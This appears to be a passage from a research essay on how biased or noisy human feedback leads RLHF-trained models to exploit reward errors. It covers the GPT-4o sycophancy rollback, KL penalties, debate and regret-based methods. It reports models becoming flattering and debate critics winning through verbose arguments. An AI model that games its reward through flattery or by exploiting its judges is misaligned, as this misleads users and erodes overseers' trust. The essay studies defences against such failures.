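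The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not detect the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, but users rated it well in comparisons with the old version, and OpenAI released the update.

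Those comparisons relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. If users overrate flattery when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they will probably overrate it in a trial too, so a good trial result was weak evidence that the training had worked.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings make models more sycophantic than ratings by independent people do, because a user who holds a false belief tends to prefer an answer that confirms it. The GPT-4o case fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, since OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of these ratings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for user feedback has produced misleading behavior in deployed systems; their doubts concern feedback from paid annotators.

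### Neural networks tolerate noisy labels

Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits even when the training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. Some people therefore ask why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

The network still learns to recognize the digits because the wrong labels are spread evenly. If a picture of a 3 has one correct label and twenty random ones, then on average the random labels give each of the ten digits two labels, and the correct label brings the total for "3" to three, the most of any digit. If those twenty labels were all "8", the network would learn to call the picture an 8. The comparison with digits therefore supports the claim that learning can tolerate noise, but not that it can tolerate systematic bias.

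The two tasks also differ in where their inputs come from. A digit reader's pictures come from outside, so a mistake on one strange picture in 10,000 hardly matters. A reward model scores answers produced by the policy it is training, so if one strange answer in 10,000 scores far too high, training makes that answer common. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) make the same distinction in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, writing that optimization amplifies an estimator's errors instead of averaging over them.

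### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty limits the search, and its effect on any particular error depends on how often the starting model makes that error. If the starting model gives an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the starting model, and the penalty is τ times that. The table uses the earlier example, in which the error adds 5 to the reward and τ is 0.5.

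| How often the starting model gives the overrated answer | Cost of always giving it | Share after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 | 2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 13.8 | About 2 in 100 million |

The penalty works well against behavior that the starting model almost never shows, such as threatening a rater. It is much less effective against flattery, padding or false confidence, because models trained on human writing already produce these often. Quantilization has the same strength and weakness, since it limits how many times more likely an answer can become than it was under the starting model.

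The penalty also protects less if developers use the trained model as the starting point for another round of training. If the first round raised an overrated answer's probability to 2%, a second round with the same penalty and the same error would raise it above 99%.

A larger τ gives more protection but less improvement. In an early study of text summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that as they relaxed the penalty, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Finding the best setting requires some measure of true reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that early stopping has the same problem, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

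### Labeling the new answers

Developers can ask people to rate the trained policy's outputs and then retrain the reward model on those ratings. This corrects errors that the reward model makes but human raters don't. For example, some of the over-optimized summaries in the 2020 study contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". The reward model scored these summaries highly, but any human reader would have rejected them.

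Hahm and colleagues tried repeated labeling on their keyword problem. For three rounds the keyword spread much as before, but it spread more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth. The best policy from each earlier round used the keyword in nearly every answer, so in most of the new pairs both answers contained it, and the keyword no longer predicted which answer won. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

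Formenti and colleagues look for the reward model's errors before the policy learns to exploit them. They train several preference models on the same data, then train one language model to write an answer and another to write an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible. People can then label these pairs. In tests where another model supplied the true preferences, the method found more pairs on which the preference models' average prediction was clearly wrong. It can miss an error that all the preference models share, because they won't disagree about it.

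New labels help with the raters' own errors only when the trained model's behavior becomes so blatant that people notice, as ChatGPT's users did within days. Otherwise, people who overrate flattery will overrate it in the new answers too, and each round will reinforce the mistake. Extra effort from raters may not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident in a model's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research.

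### Training against the worst reward error

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and reduces the influence of its least reliable scores on the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) start from a common training method that samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a scoring error turns a bad answer's advantage from negative to positive, training reinforces that answer.

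The last layer of a reward model turns a list of features h into a score by multiplying it by a list of weights w. If h̄ is the average of h over the sampled answers, an answer's advantage is

A = w·(h − h̄)

Changing w by a vector of length δ can change A by at most δ·‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that reverses the sign therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues assume that an adversary may change w by up to δ, separately for each answer, and they train on the worst-case advantage, A·(1 − δ/Δ). Suppose two answers have an advantage of 1, but the first differs from the average answer by 2 and the second by 10, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the first keeps 90% of its advantage and the second keeps 50%. An unusual answer therefore needs a higher score than an ordinary one to have the same influence.

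Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction-following, using a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. The method won more comparisons than the alternatives in most settings. One alternative trains several reward models and treats a score as less reliable when they disagree. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work showing that policies still exploit features that all the reward models get wrong.

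Their own method has a similar weakness because it guards against errors in estimating what raters prefer but takes those preferences as given. A bias that nearly all raters share will be firmly built into w, so flattering answers may have large, stable advantages that the method will treat as reliable.

### Debate with a limited share of wrong answers

Debate is meant to improve the overseer's judgment instead. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In their mathematics task, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to write both solutions and critiques of solutions. Its reward as a critic was higher when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't fall afterwards, compared with peaks of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

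Training also pushes the critic to exploit the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew long and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored verbose arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut short some explanations that might have helped.

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a form of debate that allows for systematic human error. One system defends a statement and the other, the critic, attacks it. They break the statement down into smaller questions until they reach ones a person can answer directly. People may all make the same mistake on some of these, so Irving assumes only that they answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, without assuming which ones. The critic may replace the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions with any answers it chooses.

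This rule keeps the defender of a false statement from winning by steering the debate toward questions that people get wrong. Those questions make up at most a share ε of the total, so the critic can mark exactly those and supply the right answers. The defender then faces a judge who makes no mistakes. If the statement is true, the critic can supply wrong answers instead, and the defender needs an argument that survives them. Irving states that, if both sides have unlimited computing power, the defender wins exactly when some argument is robust to a share ε of errors.

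The drawback is that some true statements lose. A statement that depends on a single chain of ten questions fails if the critic can rewrite any of them. If three separate chains are each enough to support the statement, it fails only if the critic can break all three.

The critic can't list every question it would mark, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it marks more than the allowed share.

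### Which questions count toward the limit

The selection argument applies to questions as well as answers, because an error rate depends on which questions are asked. Suppose people answer a million ordinary questions and get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Trained debaters choose which questions to ask, and they gain by asking ones that people get wrong. If 300 of every 1,000 questions in their debates come from those 10,000, the error rate in debates is 30%.

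A limit of 1% of ordinary questions covers all 10,000 errors, but it may also give the critic too much power. A debate about one drug might depend on only fifty of the million questions. The critic could mark all fifty, and then nobody could establish that the drug was safe. A reader of Irving's proposal raised a similar objection, using questions about whether a given computer program ever stops.

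If the limit applies instead to the questions that come up in debates, the critic can't use its whole allowance on such a small part of the ordinary questions. Developers can also sample the debate questions by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the ordinary distribution. But a 1% limit is then false in this example, and a 30% limit would let the critic overturn most arguments.

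Another reader asked how anyone could check ε, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers. Sometimes a team of experts with plenty of time can give better answers, and comparing these with the quick ones gives an estimate of ε. This estimate misses any mistake the experts also make. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This gives the most caution that still allows useful progress, which may be less than they need.

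Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, see further difficulties when debate is used to judge the claim that a new AI system is safe. Breaking the claim down leaves some questions on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Debate also combines the answers by deduction, but evidence about safety is probabilistic, and all of it may depend on the same assumption. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how the system works.

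## The same feedback read under three assumptions

The same labels can favor different answers depending on whether a designer assumes noise, bias or corruption. In an invented example, a system can respond to a prompt with answer A, which is sound, B, which is adequate, or C, which is polished. Enough raters have compared the three that sampling error is negligible. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, C to A 60%, and C to B 69%.

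| What the designer assumes | True share for C over A | True share for C over B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 60% | 69% | C |
| Polish triples the odds of being chosen | 33% | 43% | A |
| Up to 5% of each pair's labels are false | 55% to 65% | 64% to 74% | C |
| Up to 15% of each pair's labels are false | 45% to 75% | 54% to 84% | A or C |

If the errors are only noise, C is best. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels almost perfectly, since odds of 1.5 for C over A and 1.5 for A over B imply odds of 2.25 (69%) for C over B. But if C's polish triples its odds of being chosen, its true odds are 0.5 against A and 0.75 against B, so A is best and C is worst. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so the good fit isn't evidence that the raters are unbiased.

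A designer who assumes corruption considers only how far it could have moved the shares. With a limit of 5% per pair, C still beats A. With a limit of 15%, the labels show that C beats B but no longer show whether C beats A.

The bias toward polish has the same effect as changing about 27% of the C–A labels, which exceeds even the 15% limit. If C–A pairs make up 2% of the dataset, those changes amount to only about 0.5% of all labels, so a 1% limit on the whole dataset would allow for the bias. But that limit would also allow half the C–A labels to be false, in which case a 60% majority among them would not show whether C or A is better.

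### What each mistake costs

Suppose the designer considers two possibilities. If polish indicates quality, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.2. If polish misleads, A is worth 1, B is worth 0.6 and C is worth 0.2. The table shows the regret of each choice.

| Choice | Polish marks quality | Polish misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always A | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
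| C one third of the time, otherwise A | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A designer who wants the lowest average regret should choose C only if the probability that polish indicates quality is above two thirds. A designer who can't estimate that probability can instead minimize the larger of the two average regrets by choosing C a fraction x/(x + y) of the time, where x is the regret from wrongly choosing A and y is the regret from wrongly choosing C. Here that fraction is 0.4/1.2, or one third.

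Economists call this rule minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) discusses such decisions when the data are consistent with several theories. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) shows that, with two medical treatments, the rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possibility, and otherwise divides people between the two. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern when the designer assumes a limit on hidden bias. If randomizing isn't allowed, the rule picks the option with the smaller loss if it turns out to be the wrong choice, which is A in the table.

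The choice depends as much on which possibilities the designer allows for as on the rule. Under the 15% limit on false labels, C's true share against A could be up to 25 points above one half or up to 5 points below it. If regret is proportional to the distance from one half, the same rule chooses C 25/30 of the time, or 83%. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how, as the possible bias grows relative to sampling error, the rule goes from following the data to randomizing to ignoring the data.

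### Stakes, optimization and fallbacks

The choice depends on how bad each mistake is. If a misleading answer C would give a patient the wrong dose, so that choosing it carries a regret of 8 instead of 0.8, the minimax-regret rule chooses C less than 5% of the time. A designer minimizing average regret would choose C only if more than 95% sure that polish indicates quality. Randomizing lowers the expected harm, but any patient who gets the misleading answer still suffers the full harm.

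Stronger optimization increases both the gain if polish marks quality and the loss if it misleads. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, for a regret of 0.4 in either case, and developers train it on the noise-only reading of the labels. With a KL penalty of τ = 1, C's share rises to 47%, and regret falls to 0.29 if polish marks quality but rises to 0.46 if it misleads. With τ = 0.1, C's share rises to 98%, and regret becomes 0.01 or 0.79, respectively. A strongly optimized system may also write answers more polished than C, and polish may more than triple the odds that overseers prefer them.

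A safe fallback, such as referring the question to an expert, can be better than either answer. If referral has a regret of 0.2 whether or not polish marks quality, that is lower than the mixture's 0.27. A designer minimizing average regret would use the expert when the probability that polish marks quality is between 50% and 75%, choose A below that range, and choose C above it.

### Using several overseer models

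A learner can assign probabilities to several overseer models. In the example, the noise model and the bias model predict the same labels, so more comparisons of these answers won't change either model's probability. If both start at 50%, the learner chooses A, which has an average regret of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for C. Its choice depends on the starting probabilities and on which models the designer thought to include.

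Fitting a more flexible version of one model may not be enough. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated biased people and compared three learners. One assumed a rationality constant β of 1, one fitted β to the person, and one knew the true bias. When the simulated people were short-sighted, the fitted β hardly varied between reward functions, so a value fitted on one task might carry over to another. It varied more when they were over-optimistic. In either case, β only rescales the learned reward, so fitting it could never put A above C in the example.

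Another approach is to combine sources that have different weaknesses. In an example from Manski, three doctors' records put a patient's chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

The same method could settle the choice between A and C. Under the 15% limit, the crowd's labels imply that C's true share of preferences against A is 45–75%. Suppose experts' labels favor C 40% of the time and at most 8% of those labels are false, so that their range for C's true share is 32–48%. The two ranges overlap only at 45–48%, which is below half, so A is better. This works only if the crowd and the experts judge by the same standard. If the ranges didn't overlap, the designer would know that at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

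The regret bound of Shi and colleagues also combines two assumptions, random noise and a limit on total error, in one guarantee.

### Worst-case regret over a set of rewards

A designer can also apply minimax regret to a set of rewards close to the learned one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) includes every reward whose differences from the learned reward sum to at most δ over all answers to a prompt. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret in that set.

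Suppose the learned rewards are 1 for C, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and δ is 0.8. If the policy always gives C, the worst case is that A is really worth 1.4, which gives a regret of 0.4. If it gives C 75% of the time and A 25%, the worst-case regret is 0.3, which is the lowest possible.

Robust methods more often maximize the worst-case *value*, which here means giving C and A half the time each. The worst case is then a loss of 0.8 on one of the two answers, and an even split limits the damage whichever one it is. The even split ignores the learned ranking of the two. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is right, minimizing regret earns at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case value.

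But a bias can make the ranking wrong. If polish misleads, the even split earns 0.6 and the 75–25 split only 0.4. A budget of δ = 0.8 doesn't cover this case, which requires cutting C's reward by 1.2. With δ = 1.2, the method gives C two thirds of the time, twice as often as in the regret table. The larger set also includes rewards under which C is even better than it looks, and the rule guards against missing out on C in those cases too.

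To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on one reward model and measured true reward with a separate, larger one. They increased δ as the policy moved away from the starting model, because the learned reward becomes less reliable with distance. The table shows each method's highest true reward during training, measured as the improvement over the starting model.

| Training method | Highest true reward |
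|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, with growing δ | 1.43 |
| Same algorithm without robustness | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Several reward models, penalizing disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The results support using regret rather than worst-case value, but the simpler version did worse than training without any robustness. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs, so the learned ranking was mostly right, which is the condition that favors regret.

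### Correcting bias with audited labels

Auditing some labels can show whether polish misleads the crowd. Suppose careful experts judge 100 of the C–A pairs again. The crowd preferred C in 60 of them and the experts in 33, so the measured bias is 27 points. Subtracting this from the crowd's 60% on the full dataset gives a corrected preference for C of 33%.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use this idea to correct an AI "teacher" that labels far more examples than people can. Earlier methods subtract all of the measured bias. That removes the bias on average, but a small audit measures it imprecisely, and extra teacher labels don't fix this. ABC-Align subtracts only a fraction a of the measured bias, which leaves a bias of (1 − a)·B, where B is the teacher's true bias. With unlimited teacher labels, the fraction that minimizes the mean squared error is

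a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here n is the number of audited labels, and S is the part of their variance that the teacher's labels can't predict. With S = 0.2 and n = 100, a is 0.97 for a bias of 27 points, so the method subtracts nearly all of the bias. For a bias of 2 points, a is only 0.17, because the measurement error would do more harm than the bias. In training, ABC-Align applies this correction to the gradient, which sets the direction of each update, and keeps adjusting a.

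In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with human labels for 5% of the examples and a teacher's labels for the rest. The teachers were smaller reward models that disagreed with people mainly over features such as length and formatting, plus one untrained model. The table shows accuracy on new human-labeled pairs.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
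|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (untrained) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, even the last, where the teacher was untrained. Such a teacher's labels contain no useful information, so in theory the method should do no better there than human labels alone. Its five-point gain suggests that chance or some side effect of the training accounts for part of its advantage in the other rows too.

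The method also did best when the researchers used it to train language models directly. With DPO and human labels for 5% of the examples, it ranked 72% of new pairs correctly, compared with 69% for full correction and 64% for human labels alone. Human labels alone reached 68% when they covered 30% of the examples. The teacher's errors in this test were random flips of 10% of the labels, so the result shows that the method can handle noise. It doesn't show whether the method can correct a bias.

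An audit still misses any error that the auditors share. Frankel and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so their method can make an AI teacher agree with people but can't correct people's own mistakes.

As with the security holes, a random audit reveals little about rare kinds of answer. If C–A pairs are 2% of the data, a random audit of 1,000 labels contains about 20 of them, and the standard error of the measured bias is 10 to 15 points. Auditing 200 deliberately chosen C–A pairs would reduce that to 3 to 5 points, but the designer would first have to suspect that polish was the problem.

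### One method, several kinds of error

Developers who don't know which errors to expect can test a method against several. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this in which simulated raters compare clips of simulated robots. One rater is always right, one follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and one gives the wrong label 10% of the time. A fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and a fifth marks close pairs as ties. A sixth, short-sighted rater gives each step of a clip 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

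Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the raters who gave correct labels, skipped pairs or marked ties, but often did poorly with the Boltzmann rater and the one who made random mistakes. On a hard walking task, skipping pairs or marking ties worked better than always giving the correct label.

They also tried label smoothing, a common remedy that treats each label as 95% certain, but it hardly helped against random mistakes. The smoothed loss has the same form as the conservative DPO loss.

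*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) extended these tests to errors that depend on what the rater sees. It used the method from *RIME* (2024), which treats labels as unreliable if they disagree strongly with the current reward model, and reverses some of them. The table shows the true return when 30% of labels were wrong, averaged over five runs.

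| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Mostly pairs that differ in the force used | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model finds close | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Those the filter is least likely to catch | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Random errors did the most damage on the walker task and the least on the other two, so a test with random flips alone could make the method look safer or more fragile than it is. Even the errors designed to evade the filter weren't always the most damaging. Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Across all the error types and rates, the method with the filter did not clearly outperform methods without one in 94% of cases on the cheetah task and more than half on each of the others.

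Li and colleagues also used AI models as raters. On a pole-balancing task, a small model mislabeled 45.8% of the pairs, yet the system trained on its labels scored −201, where 0 is best. A system trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The model's mistakes were mostly on pairs of images that looked alike, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. On a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, even the largest model mislabeled 29.6% of the pairs, and no AI rater's labels were good enough to train a successful policy.

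Simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that existing methods did better with simulated raters than with real ones on some easy tasks. Its simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher total reward, and real people often disagreed.
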